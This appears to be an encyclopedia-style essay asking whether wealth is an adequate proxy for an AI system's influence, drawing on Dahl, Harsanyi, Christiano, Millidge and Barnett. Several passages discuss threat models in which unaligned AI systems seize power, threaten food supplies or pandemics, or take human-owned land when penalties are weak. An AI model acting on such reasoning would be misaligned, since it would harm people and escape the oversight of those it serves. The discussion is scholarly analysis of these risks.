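# Measuring an AI system's influence on society: whether economic power is an adequate measure

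## What it means to measure an AI system's influence

The influence of an artificial intelligence (AI) system on a society is the difference the system makes to what people and institutions there do or believe. The system may be a chatbot that recommends products, a program that trades shares, or software that a welfare office uses to decide claims. Money is the most convenient measure of such activity because it is recorded in accounts and can be compared from year to year. A proxy is an easily measured quantity used in place of one that is hard to measure. Whether money is an adequate proxy for an AI system's influence depends on what else influence consists of and on how people could tell that the proxy was wrong.

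### Three forms of power

Economic power is the ability to get things done by paying, investing, or withholding money, goods or work. An AI system that approves or refuses loans has some economic power. Political power is the ability to make, enforce or block binding public decisions, and software that decides who receives a public benefit has some of it. Social power is the ability to shape beliefs, attention, habits and loyalties, as a program does when it selects the news and posts people see. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) mentions all three kinds of system. It argues that some AI systems now function as a fourth actor in society beside people, the state and enterprises, whether or not the systems are conscious. It lists five powers (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical), and the epistemic and narrative powers together come close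 to social power.

The forms overlap in their effects, since a refused benefit costs the claimant money just as a refused loan does, but they differ in why people comply. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1922) described a large bank that can force other banks into a cartel because they need it. He did not call this authority. The bank would have authority if its managers could give the other banks orders and expect them to obey because they were orders, whatever the content. He admitted that the distinction blurs in practice, with many steps between ordinary debt and debt slavery. By his distinction, the AI lender has only economic power, while the benefits software is used to exercise authority, because the office's decision binds the claimant.

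### Dahl's measure

Weber defined power in general as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out their own will "despite resistance", whatever the basis for that probability. The American political scientist Robert Dahl also used probability in *The Concept of Power* (1957), but in his definition A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A man on a street corner who orders drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, even though they all comply, because they would have kept right anyway, whereas a policeman who diverts them from their usual route does have power over them.

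The change matters for AI because Weber's definition requires a will, and people disagree about whether an AI system has one. Dahl wrote that his measure was independent of what A intends. The political scientist David Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, disputes the looser reading of the definition itself, in which power doesn't require intent, because "getting" someone to do something implies purpose in ordinary English. The looser reading is more useful for AI, since it lets a researcher measure a system's effects without first settling whether it has intentions or what they are. Applying the definition to AI still extends it beyond Dahl's use, since he limited his actors to human beings and human groups.

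Dahl turned the definition into a subtraction:

M = (probability that B does x if A acts) − (probability that B does x if A does not act)

Dahl wrote the two probabilities as p1 and p2, so M = p1 − p2. In one of his examples, a student has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. When Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in 100, so M is 0.98. If both probabilities are equal, M is zero and there is no power. M can also be negative, as it would be for a father whose son goes swimming whenever he is asked to stay home and mow the lawn.

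Suppose a chatbot recommends running shoes. Of every 100 people who ask for advice, 12 would buy brand X without a recommendation and 30 buy it after one, so M is 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18. Now suppose the chatbot recommends the market leader, which 60 in 100 would have bought anyway, and 62 buy it. M is then 0.62 − 0.60 = 0.02. The chatbot's influence is a ninth as large in the second case, but a commission on sales would be higher because about twice as many people buy the recommended shoes.

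*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 frequent readers of e-books each chose a title from a real catalogue. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. When participants used a search page that placed sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% picked one. The figure was 26.8% with a chatbot that listed sponsored titles first and described them neutrally, and 61.2% with a chatbot instructed to persuade. M for the persuading chatbot is therefore 0.344 against the neutral chatbot and 0.388 against the search page. Neither is the one true value, because M depends on what counts as "not acting", and a value of M means little unless its user states this. The stakes were low because the book was free, and the same chatbot might have far less effect on someone's choice of mortgage or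 vote.

Dahl knew that poor data can easily spoil the measure. He and two colleagues used recorded votes to rank 34 United States senators by influence, and he pointed out that a senator who always guessed how the majority would vote and joined it would rank first without influencing anyone. He called this the problem of the chameleon. The same problem arises with a recommendation system that predicts what people were already about to choose, so its hit rate doesn't measure its power. Timing can expose the error, because an influence must come before its effect. In a hypothetical example of Dahl's, a corporation's president announces every new policy and employees comply at once, but an investigator finds that the head of sales had proposed each policy to the president first.

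Even good values of M do not add up to one score, because power also varies in how many people respond and what they do, and Dahl found no valid way to combine these with the change in probability. He could make ten students attend a Friday examination, and the New Haven police could stop half the students near his office from overstaying their parking time. He thought no one could say who had more power without first declaring the two cases comparable. The same problem arises in comparing a chatbot that nudges a million shoppers with a drafting tool that rewrites one clause of a statute. Much of money's appeal as a proxy is that it provides a common unit, which influence lacks.

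### Counting what an actor has, or what it changed

Dahl's M is an outcome measure, meaning that it measures how far an actor changed what happened. A resource measure counts what an actor has, such as wealth or weapons or, for an AI system, computing power and users. *Three approaches to the measurement of power in international relations* (2009) compares these two approaches with a third, control over other actors, and argues for measuring control over outcomes, partly because only that approach allows for interdependence and collective action.

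Anyone can count resources in advance, but Dahl treated them as the base of power, which he described as inert until somebody exploits it. In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), Baldwin used the label "the paradox of unrealized power" for the frequent cases where the side with more resources loses, as the United States did in Vietnam. One explanation is that the losing side lacked skill or nerve, or had bad luck. Baldwin put more weight on the setting, since a strong bridge hand is no help in poker. The threat of nuclear attack may deter a hostile state, but it guarantees defeat for anyone who tries it on the voters in a mayoral election.

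This problem affects money less than most resources. Baldwin expected money to rank high on any list of resources ordered by range of uses. He noted that the owner of an oil field can easily exchange it for a factory, but the owner of a nuclear deterrent cannot exchange it for leadership of the Third World. This is a serious argument for choosing money if only one resource can be counted. But Baldwin also listed money among the assets that can become liabilities in the wrong setting.

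Outcome measures have different faults. They are available only after the outcome has happened, and each covers a single issue. Averaging them would hide how much a person's influence varies between issues. In Dahl's ranking, Senator Byrd was fourth of 34 on tax and economic policy but in the lowest group on foreign policy, while Senator Magnuson tied for first on foreign policy but was in the lowest group on tax.

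A simple count of wins also mixes power with luck. In *Power and Luck*, Lukes and Haglund (2005) explain how the political theorist Brian Barry distinguished the two. Luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness is the amount by which trying raises that probability. In Dahl's symbols, luck is p2 and decisiveness is p1 − p2, so the success rate p1 is their sum. Mexico's interests may coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, which on Barry's account would make Mexico luckier but not more powerful.

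Lukes and Haglund argue that later writers hide power when they use this idea to call business owners lucky. Owners regularly get the policies they want without lobbying for them, because governments that depend on investment for re-election avoid crossing them. The objection also counts against the 1957 formula, which compares acting with not acting. If a city's hospitals came to depend on one AI system, the system's owner might never need to threaten to withdraw it. The council would avoid any rule that risked losing it, and M would be zero on every vote. Baldwin reports that Dahl revised his definition in 1976 to start from A's preferences, which makes this kind of anticipation easier to count.

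### System, owner and user

The phrase "the chatbot's influence" does not distinguish between the system, the company that owns it and the users who act on its output. If a company owned the chatbot in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues and sold the sponsorship, for example, the phrase would cover the chatbot, the company and a reader who ended the experiment with a sponsored book.

With the chatbot and the layout held constant, the instruction to persuade raised the rate by 34.4 points, from 26.8% to 61.2%. The company can take credit for the increase because it gave the instruction. The system can also be given credit, because the instruction was general and the model found the words for each reader. To measure the system's part, a researcher would give the same instruction to a weaker system and compare the results. The experiment does not allow that comparison, because its five models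 were all near the frontier and did not differ significantly from one another.

The reader also played a part, since they made the choice and could have asked differently. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes tests of what a user can do when an operator steers a chatbot towards sponsored products. The most effective user request cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. These three credits will not sum to 100%, because each is measured by changing one party's conduct while holding the other two fixed.

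Financial accounts may not capture an AI system's influence. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) traces web browsing after chatbots named a brand and finds that people with no observed tie to the brand then searched for it or visited its site or a retailer's. Last-click analytics, which credit a visit to the final link before it, attributed almost none of this to the assistant, so accounts based on them would show almost none of its influence. The data cover visits, not sales, and without random assignment, some other prompt in the same session could explain part of the effect.

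The distinction between holders also applies to politics. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes between a group of humans using AI systems to seize power and AI systems seizing it themselves. A company's revenue could be the same in either case. Some researchers consider only the human side. For example, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose in *The AI Power Disparity Index* (2025) to score the groups that shape AI, leaving aside the power of the algorithms.

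### Which money figure

"Economic power" could mean any of four quantities. Revenue is everything an actor takes in over a period, before costs. Income share is the actor's income as a fraction of all income in the economy, so it rises only when the actor's income grows relative to everyone else's. Wealth is what the actor owns at a given moment minus what it owes. Freely usable funds, or net resources, are what the actor has left to spend as it likes after paying the costs of keeping itself going.

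Different measures of economic power can rank the same AI systems differently. Suppose one system brings in $100 million a year and costs $97 million to run, while another brings in $10 million and costs $4 million. The first has ten times the revenue, but the second leaves twice as much to spend, $6 million against $3 million. Revenue can also change when share of income does not. If every income in the economy doubles, a system's revenue doubles but its share of total income stays the same. Wealth can mislead too, because the owner of a data centre can't spend its value on advertising without selling it or borrowing against it.

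The argument for subtracting costs comes from the study of states. In *The Power of Nations*, Beckley (2018) argues that gross figures such as population and national output are misleading, and that analysts should subtract a country's liabilities from its assets. This reasoning suits AI well because the systems are expensive to run. Salvi and colleagues note that use of language models continues to outpace revenue.

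Each figure also has to be attributed to a particular holder. Revenue from a chatbot's subscriptions belongs to the company that sells them. An AI agent with a purchasing budget directs someone else's money, and unless the law lets a system own property, its wealth is zero however much it spends. The closest thing to a system's own economic power is probably the amount of money it can commit without human approval, which cannot be determined from a company's revenue and wealth.

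### Three tests for a proxy

A money figure can stand in for influence only if the two behave alike, and it is possible to check this in three ways.

If wealth is a good proxy for power, the richer party should get its way more often in disputes where the parties want different things. Without that restriction, the count would include wins by parties that were merely lucky and by chameleons, who side with whoever is likely to win. Barry's account suggests a stricter test, because it measures power by how much opposition an actor can overcome. On that test, the richer side should keep winning as more people oppose it.

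Dahl's rule about timing applies to the proxy, so it matters whether the money figure changes before or after influence does. A figure that rises first may give warning, although a third factor, such as a more capable model, could be driving both. A figure that rises only after people have changed their habits is a record of influence, which is useful to a historian but of little use to a regulator who hopes to act in time.

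One test of a measure of influence is whether it detects influence held without money. The book experiment contains a small case in which a monetary measure failed this test. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant difference between the search page and any version of the chatbot. Persuasion had changed which book people took but had not measurably changed how many valued it above a dollar, so an observer who saw only the second choice would have concluded that the chatbot had no effect. To run this test on a larger scale, researchers have to select cases by influence and then look up the money, because a sample of the rich would leave out cases of influence without money.

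## The view that wealth is the best single measure

The strongest case for judging an AI system's influence by its wealth comes from writers who were mostly discussing other subjects, such as bargaining theory or the dangers of advanced AI. Dahl expected research on power to produce many theories of limited scope, each with its own definition. An advocate of wealth can reply that a regulator with many definitions has no way to rank two AI systems, and that a rough common measure is better than none.

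### Money as general-purpose power

Research on AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power from people, uses a broad idea of power. Bales follows the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in treating power roughly as anything that helps many kinds of agents pursue many different objectives. His first example is money. A system that aims to cure a disease and a system that aims to corner the copper market can both use it, and neither has to know in advance what it needs to buy. More money usually helps more, so many goal-driven systems might keep seeking it, although Bales guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably.

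Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lists tasks that give significant power today to anyone who performs them at an advanced level. They include scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. Someone who favors wealth as the measure can accept the whole list, because most of these skills have a market. Companies hire scientists and advertising agencies, and an AI system that persuades well can sell that service. If the market works, the price of a skill already reflects what it can achieve.

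There is also a practical argument for using wealth as the measure, which Baldwin explains in *Money and Power* (1971) better than most of its advocates do. In a barter economy with 500,000 goods, each good would have 499,999 prices. People avoided this by agreeing to state every price in terms of one good, and Baldwin argues that purchasing power is easy to measure only because of that agreement. Soldiers and votes are as easy to count as pigs or dollars, but nobody has settled how many votes a tank is worth. Advocates of wealth as the measure propose extending the agreement by putting a dollar value on tanks, votes and audiences, much as accountants already do with brands.

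Baldwin thought it would be foolish to pretend that people had agreed on a unit of political value. He also distinguished money from purchasing power. Purchasing power is a relation in which A gets B to sell something, and money is a resource that usually makes this possible. Money fails for some goods, such as atomic bombs and certain kinds of friendship, and in some places. For example, an American quarter does not work in a French vending machine. Sometimes having an honest face or knowing the seller works almost as well as money.

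This shows that Carlsmith's definition differs from Dahl's. Bales distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things, from power-over, which is power in Dahl's sense. He borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides, with the team's consent, how the players train and who plays where. The coach has power over the players without buying it from them. A fortune is good evidence of power-to, but to treat it as evidence of power-over, an advocate of wealth as the measure has to explain what happens when one party spends resources to influence another.

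### Harsanyi's two costs

Dahl's M measures only how far A changes the probability of B's action. The economist John Harsanyi argued in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining* (1962) that an adequate measure also needs two opportunity costs. The first is the value of what A gives up to acquire or use its power, which he called the costs of A's power. The second is the value of what B would lose by refusing, which he called the strength of A's power. Rausser and Swinnen credit Harsanyi with bringing the rigour of game theory to a subject that they say only sociologists had studied until then, though Dahl was a political scientist and had already proposed a formula.

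Suppose an AI system that buys food for a hospital wants a bakery to deliver on Sundays. Opening on Sunday would cost the bakery $300, and the system offers a bonus of $500. A refusal would cost the bakery the $500 bonus, so that is the strength of the system's power. The bakery agrees, because refusing would cost it more than complying. The system's own cost is the $500 plus, say, $10 of computing. Two other AI systems put pressure on the same bakery in different ways:

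| Form of influence | What the system does | Cost to the system's side | Cost to the bakery of complying | Cost to the bakery of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Hospital buyer offers a bonus for Sunday delivery | $510 | $300 | $500 |
| Social | Food-guide chatbot will stop recommending the bakery unless it lists allergens | $50 | $1,000 | $8,000 |
| Political | City inspection software orders a new filter, and the bakery loses its licence if it refuses | $400 | $3,000 | $20,000 |

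The bakery complies each time. If it would have done none of these things unprompted, M is 1 in every row, so Dahl's measure cannot distinguish the rows. By Harsanyi's measure, the chatbot's hold over the bakery is sixteen times as strong as the hospital buyer's, and the city's is forty times as strong. An advocate of wealth can therefore claim that the common unit Dahl lacked is the monetary value of what people would lose by refusing.

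Money also helps to explain the probabilities in Dahl's formula. Suppose the costs of opening on Sunday for 100 bakeries are spread evenly between nothing and $1,000, and none would open without a bonus. A bonus of $500 persuades 50 of them, so M is 0.5 and the total bill is $25,000. A bonus of $800 persuades 80, so M is 0.8 and the bill is $64,000. The additional 30 bakeries add $1,300 each to the bill. Baldwin argues in *Power and Social Exchange* (1978) that it is pointless to ask whether General Motors is willing to provide you with a car until somebody names a price, and that the same is true of asking whether B is willing to do what A wants. On this account, a richer system can persuade more people, though each additional person costs more than the last.

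Yet the table is a problem for using wealth itself as the measure, because the chatbot has the second-strongest hold and spends the least. Harsanyi's unit is money, but the sums in the table are what the bakery stands to lose, not the wealth of the system applying the pressure. Wealth limits influence most directly when a system offers payment, because it has to pay every time the offer works. A successful threat costs little because nobody has to carry it out.

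Bargaining further weakens the link between wealth and influence. Harsanyi used game theory to develop a separate measure for cases where each side can put pressure on the other, but John Nash's simpler bargaining model shows the difficulty. It starts from what each side would get if talks failed and, when the parties are dividing money, splits the remaining gain equally. Suppose Sunday delivery is worth $900 to the hospital and costs the bakery $300. If there is no other bakery in town, they split the $600 gain equally, so the price is $600. If a second bakery would deliver for $400, the hospital can be sure of a $500 gain elsewhere. That leaves only $100 to split, and the price falls to $350. The hospital's bank balance is not part of either calculation. Money can often buy alternatives, since a rich hospital could build its own bakery, but the hospital gets better terms because it has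 an alternative, and a poor hospital in a town full of bakeries has one too.

The most serious problem is influence that B never notices. Baldwin imagines that A secretly controls the temperature in B's room and so gets B to take off a sweater. B has not refused anything or weighed any cost. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, readers would have lost no money by ignoring the persuasive chatbot, so the strength of its power in money terms was zero, although M against the neutral chatbot was 0.344. Nagel (1968), in *Some questions about the concept of power*, objected that Dahl's conditions left out influence through manipulated information and anticipated reactions, and proposed changing Harsanyi's version to include both.

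Baldwin also reports Nagel's argument that A's spending partly reflects B's power over A, since A has to pay, threaten or monitor because B is reluctant. If one system pays $5,000 for a favour that another gets for $500, the larger payment suggests a weaker position. Nagel later qualified this argument because the weaker party's effects on the stronger party don't always follow from what the weaker party wants. Even so, an analyst who measured influence by total spending would sometimes rank the weaker actor higher.

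A dollar also matters more to some people than to others. Losing $8,000 might close a small bakery but would barely affect a national chain. Harsanyi's measure is therefore safest for comparing several pressures on one party, as in the table, and much less safe for ranking a system that influences the poor against one that influences the rich.

### From a share of resources to a share of the future

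Harsanyi's measure deals with one actor's influence on another. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), proposed the strategy-stealing assumption, which connects a group's share of resources to its share of influence over the long-run future.

The name comes from an argument about two-player games such as noughts and crosses. Suppose the second player had a strategy that guaranteed a win. The first player could make any opening move, ignore it, and then follow that strategy as if playing second. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. The argument only works if both players have the same moves available and an extra move never hurts. Chess doesn't meet the second condition, because sometimes every move a player can make worsens their position.

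Christiano borrowed the idea of symmetry. He assumed that if an unaligned AI, one with goals its makers did not intend, finds a good strategy for shaping the future, then a group of humans of similar size, with aligned AI systems to help them, has an analogous strategy that would capture a similar amount of flexible influence. The humans don't have to spy on their rival, because their own AI systems can look for a strategy by the same methods the rival used.

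Flexible influence is influence that its holder can later use for many purposes. Examples include money, computers, land, useful technology, control of strategic places and a good reputation. It matters because the unaligned AI may know exactly what it wants while the humans are still working out what they want. They can't copy its plan for reaching its goal, but they can copy how it gathers flexible influence and decide later how to use their own.

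Christiano got from equal groups to proportional shares by relying on work by Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, about games in which many players act at once and their payoffs add up to a fixed total. In a simplified version, the world's resources are divided into 100 equal blocks with different owners, and all influence over the future adds up to 1. If one owner found a strategy worth more than 1/100, the others could adopt it too, but they can't all get more than 1/100 of a fixed total. The advantage therefore disappears as the strategy spreads, and a coalition that owns 30 blocks should end up with about 30% of the influence. Taylor's theorems are narrower than this version. One covers a very specific type of game, and the other assumes a coalition of a certain size that knows the other players' strategies in advance.

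If the assumption holds, a group's share of resources today forecasts its later influence, whether through trade, elections or persuasion, because others would copy any route that worked unusually well. The right monetary measure would be a share of total wealth, not revenue. Wars provide some historical support, since Beckley found that resources net of costs tracked their outcomes better than gross resources did. But the resources Christiano counts include reputation and strategic position, which have no reliable price, so wealth can represent the whole set only if its owner could use it to buy the rest.

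Christiano himself listed eleven ways the assumption could fail. Several arise because some goals are easier to pursue than others. People can more easily build an AI system or institution to pursue something they can check, such as profit, than something they can't, such as a good life for everyone. A group with a simple goal can also stay united more easily. So of two groups with the same wealth, the one with the simpler goal would gain influence faster.

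Other failures arise because people are fragile in ways that machines are not. An unaligned AI could threaten food supplies or start a pandemic, and humans could not usefully retaliate in the same way. People also want to stay in contact with the world, which exposes them to persuasion that might change their values. Influence is also not really a fixed total. A group willing to destroy valuable things can use the threat in bargaining, and a small group can leave others to pay for public goods that benefit everyone, such as protection against extinction. Measuring wealth alone would miss the influence that comes from threats, persuasion and unity.

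Christiano still judged the assumption mostly true, while some readers thought his own list showed that it was mostly false. One critic compared the situation to playing chess against a superhuman program. A player may see that the program keeps getting better positions but be unable to do the same without handing every move to another program. Similarly, a human group that insists on understanding its own strategy would lose ground to an AI with equal resources and no such requirement.

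In a talk on competition after human-level AI arrives, Carlsmith raises a different worry, that even if engineers solve alignment, good values may lose to "locust-like" ones that maximise growth and power for their own sake. For example, suppose two groups begin with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and grows by 5% a year, while the other spends some of its returns on living well and grows by 4%. After 100 years of compound growth, the second group's share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50% to about 28%.

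Christiano answered a milder form of this objection. He suggested counting only a group's long-term preferences, so that a less patient group, one with less interest in the distant future, starts with a smaller stake. Unaligned AI would then gain a one-time advantage. This works if the less patient group sets aside a fund at the start and lets it grow untouched at 5%. If the group keeps spending from all its wealth, it falls further behind each year, and its starting share of wealth becomes a worse forecast over longer periods.

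### What money buys once AI does the work

These arguments treat the usefulness of money as fixed. The essayist L Rudolf L argues that it will rise sharply with labour-replacing AI, meaning AI that does almost all of today's paid work better, faster or more cheaply than people do. He uses "capital" to mean both money and the factories, data centres and software it pays for.

He argues that money is at present a surprisingly poor way to get the best work. A rich person without skill in a field struggles to recognise it in others. Talented people are rare, and many care more about a mission than about pay. His main example is Blue Origin, the rocket company that Jeff Bezos started two years before SpaceX was founded. Blue Origin had much better funding for most of its history and employs almost as many people (about 11,000 against 13,000), but SpaceX has far outperformed it. He also points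 to the Wright brothers, who had the resources of a bicycle shop and beat Samuel Langley's well-funded project to powered flight.

AI would remove most of these obstacles. When an AI system that does research makes a breakthrough, anyone who can pay for the computing can run a copy of it, so a buyer who can't judge talent can choose a system that has already succeeded. Copying also increases competition and lowers the price. AI systems would also do dull work that a great mathematician would refuse. Suppose that today a backer's fortune raises the chance of building a successful rocket from 5% to only 25%, because the backer may hire the wrong team. If AI engineers would raise that chance to 90%, the M of the fortune would grow from 0.20 to 0.85.

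Rudolf also argues that people without money would lose influence. Workers can strike, part of the military can threaten a coup, and a state that wants to be rich and strong has reason to educate its citizens and give them some freedom. If AI supplies the labour and the military strength, that leverage and that incentive both weaken. Rudolf expects scientists, founders and intellectuals to lose most of their chances of rising from modest beginnings to great influence. He also expects the resulting order to last, because he accepts the historian Walter Scheidel's conclusion that only total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics have greatly reduced inequality. Wealth would then be a better proxy for influence, because each dollar would buy more of it and people without money would have less.

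Rudolf allows for some exceptions. He thinks politics may be among the careers AI affects least, because most people want a human in office and politicians make the rules about what is allowed. He also notes that AI could make campaigns cheaper, which would help poorer candidates unless expensive AI were much better than cheap AI. His remark that buyers can purchase an AI's effort within the bounds of its safety training implies a further exception. Whoever sets those bounds decides which results are not for sale, even to a customer with ten times the money.

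One objection in the debate that followed his essay was that the influence of a sum of money depends on how much everyone else is spending on the same question. One critic pointed out that people trying to shape how companies build advanced AI now compete with only billions of dollars, whereas people saving for the world afterwards will compete with nearly all the world's wealth. Another participant put that wealth at $500 trillion, which makes $1 million two billionths of the total. He also supposed that donors would give about $10 billion to AI safety before the crucial decisions. One million dollars is one ten-thousandth of that sum, a share 50,000 times as large. He added that saved money could still have more influence than its share later, because most people would spend theirs on other things. On either account, two actors of equal wealth could differ enormously in influence depending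 on when they spent it and on what.

Rudolf's argument is also about owners, whether people, companies or states. In this argument, AI systems do the work and whoever pays for them has the influence. Beren Millidge replies that owning capital will not be enough to keep humans in control.

### Barnett's forecast of a peaceful transfer

Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, predicts that AI will fundamentally raise the rate of economic growth, whereas earlier technologies only continued the existing trend. He expects that AI systems, together with humans who upgrade their own thinking, would probably gain most wealth, political influence and social power. Ordinary humans would become economically obsolete, but they would not be killed en masse. They would have time to prepare, and could retire comfortably or upload their minds to join the AIs.

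Barnett's forecast suits the wealth view because the three forms of power move in the same direction, and the change happens largely through trade and law. Tracking the share of property held by AI systems could therefore show power changing hands. But Barnett also predicts a series of fundamental legal reforms to accommodate non-human minds. Figures for AI systems' wealth would not show any influence they had on the reform that first let them own property.

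It may also be hard to say whose wealth is being counted. When a critic asked how many separate AIs there would be, Barnett said it depends on what counts as one AI, and compared the question to counting ants, where the unit can be either the insect or the colony. If 10,000 copies of a system share their memories and funds, the figures could show them as 10,000 modest accounts or as one very large one.

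The same critic attacked the role of trade, arguing that people trade and specialise because they have different skills and can't easily pass them on. AI systems can copy themselves and merge their weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, so they might have little need to trade, especially with humans. Barnett replied that people can trade anything they own. Retired people mostly exchange property and welfare payments for what they need, and humans could do the same after their labour lost its value.

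That explains how humans could go on buying things, but not why AI systems would respect what humans own. Suppose a human owns land worth $150,000 a year to a group of AI systems, and rents it to them for $100,000. The systems gain $50,000 a year by renting. Seizing the land would gain them $150,000 a year, minus whatever the courts and police could make them lose. Renting is better for them only if that loss is more than $100,000 a year. Until the systems stopped paying, the owner's wealth on paper would be the same whether the expected penalty was $90,000 or $110,000.

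## The view that wealth depends on political power

The wealth people hold today depends on courts and police, just as the human landowner's rent would in Barnett's forecast. A bank balance is a bank's promise, and it has value because a judge will order the bank to pay and officials will enforce that order. If so, a figure for wealth shows how much a state is currently willing to protect, and it measures power only while that protection lasts.

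### Property as an enforceable claim

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, wrote that property and law "are born together, and die together". He thought of property as an expectation, such as a field owner's expectation of harvesting the crop because the law will keep other people out. Some possessions depend less on law than others. A hidden gold coin can outlast a government, but a share in a company usually can't, since it consists of an entry in a register and a right to sue. Most of an AI company's wealth also depends on law, including its patents, computing contracts and permission to sell abroad. An AI system with its own funds would be even more vulnerable, because a state could deny it ownership under existing law but would have to change the law to stop a person from owning things.

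Someone who favours wealth as the measure can reply that prices already account for the risk of seizure, but two companies with the same price can have very different prospects of defying the government. Suppose a company would be worth $100 billion under a government certain to respect its property, and investors see a 20% chance that the actual government will take everything. The company should sell for about $80 billion, but another company worth $80 billion might be entirely safe. Prices also account for the risk accurately only if investors judge the odds well, and investors in Yukos and Ant Group judged them badly.

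### Millidge on owners who lose control

Beren Millidge expects humans to lose control even if there is peace, property is secure and humans own all the capital when AI begins to do most of the work. He compares them to the landowning aristocracies of Europe, which held most of the capital and ran most of the governments when the Industrial Revolution began. By his account, the aristocracies were minor players at best within 100 to 200 years.

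Part of Millidge's explanation is that industrialization changed the nature of capital. Land gave a steady return, whereas factories and railways gave higher, riskier returns and could expand much further. In principle, landowners could have sold their land and invested across the new industries. He doubts that anyone can do this well, even now, because index funds mostly cover established companies, while much of the growth in a changing economy comes from new firms whose founders need little outside money.

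Owners also don't capture everything their capital produces. A landlord could predict the yield of a field and set a rent that took nearly all of the tenant's surplus, but he couldn't predict what a factory on the same site would earn. Suppose an investor can't tell two AI-run ventures apart and lends to both at 10%. One earns 12% on the money and the other earns 40%. The second keeps 30 cents a year on every dollar it borrowed and can soon finance itself.

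This leakage compounds. Suppose the economy doubles in each period, and people who already own capital capture half of the new wealth in proportion to their holdings. The original owners' share falls from 100% to 75% after one doubling and to about 24% after five, although their wealth has by then grown more than sevenfold. Millidge expects humans to live far better than today while their share of the economy shrinks towards zero. Tracking human wealth in dollars would miss this decline.

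Investors may not control a company even while they own it, because managers know the business and have strong reasons to attend to it, while scattered investors don't. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, contains a clear example. The co-founders' company holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters and no economic rights. A trust, whose stock also has no economic rights, can choose a majority of the board. Public investors get a claim on the profits but can't outvote the founders. Millidge thinks the gap between ownership and control would widen if AI systems ran companies faster than their owners could follow.

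Millidge expects human political power to last longer than human economic power, because states have been growing stronger and welfare systems larger. Governments could then tax the AI economy and pass the money to people who had no part in it. One reader asked why very powerful AI systems would keep an economic order that gave them no property rights. Another made a more damaging objection. If humans had AI managers that were reliably loyal and as capable as any other AI systems, those managers would have no conflicting aims and no private knowledge to exploit. It would be as if the aristocrats had owned the same share of the industrialists as of the land, and those industrialists had worked devotedly to enrich them. Millidge's conclusion therefore depends on alignment failing or costing too much, and his history can't settle whether it will, because aristocrats never owned industrialists.

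### How the aristocracy actually declined

Readers also disputed the history. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the families that kept their wealth. Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles in the eighteenth century, and most of their descendants don't live on rents. Both readers could be right, since a family can keep a fortune long after it stops governing.

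Britain is the best test because it industrialised first and did so without a revolution. Farmland fell from more than half of national wealth around 1700 to under a tenth by 1910, much as Millidge's account would predict. Yet the historian W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners made up more than half of the very wealthiest people in Britain until about 1880. Some owned land with coal under it or land that London was expanding onto. Landowners also continued to govern. Lord Salisbury, who sat in the House of Lords, was still prime minister in 1902.

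The landowners' steep decline came late, and much of it had political causes. Parliament had repealed the Corn Laws, the tariffs on imported grain, in 1846, so when cheap American wheat arrived in the 1870s, no tariff kept it out and rents fell. By 1884 most male farm labourers could vote. Parliament raised taxes on inherited estates in 1894 and removed the Lords' power to block budgets in 1911. Governments elsewhere acted more abruptly. French revolutionaries had abolished feudal dues by 1793, and several eastern European states broke up great estates after the world wars.

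The comparison holds better for the outcome than for the cause. Millidge's peaceful dilution did happen in Britain, but a class with its political position mostly intact kept its fortunes through a century of industrial growth. Humans who kept control of their legislatures might similarly keep more than he expects. The order of events is also a problem for anyone who measures power by wealth, because the vote widened before the fortunes shrank. An observer who looked only at rich lists in 1880 would have missed the change.

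### Yukos, 2003

The Russian oil company Yukos lost everything in four years. Its main owner, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, was the richest person in Russia, and *Forbes* estimated his fortune at about $15 billion. His group had obtained 78% of Yukos in the mid-1990s for a little over $300 million, in privatisation auctions that favoured insiders. By the autumn of 2003 the company's market value was more than $30 billion. Khodorkovsky had financed opposition parties and, at a televised meeting that February, had confronted President Vladimir Putin about official corruption. Armed officers arrested him in October.

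The state used tax law against Yukos. Officials ruled that the company had avoided tax by selling its oil through shell companies in low-tax regions, and they billed it more than $20 billion, including penalties, for 2000 to 2004. Courts froze the company's assets, which made it harder to raise the money. In December 2004 bailiffs auctioned the subsidiary that pumped about 60% of its oil. A company unknown in the industry bought the subsidiary for about $9.4 billion, and within days the state oil company Rosneft bought that company. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006 and ceased to exist in 2007.

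The tax case had some basis. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the shell companies were shams, but it found the enforcement disproportionate and in 2014 ordered Russia to pay shareholders about €1.9 billion. That same month an arbitration tribunal in The Hague awarded the former majority shareholders $50 billion, after concluding that Russia's main aim was to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets. Russia refused to pay. The award exceeds Yukos's 2003 stock market value, but its holders can collect only by finding Russian property in countries whose courts will help them seize it. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison and left Russia with a small fraction of his fortune.

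### Ant Group, 2020

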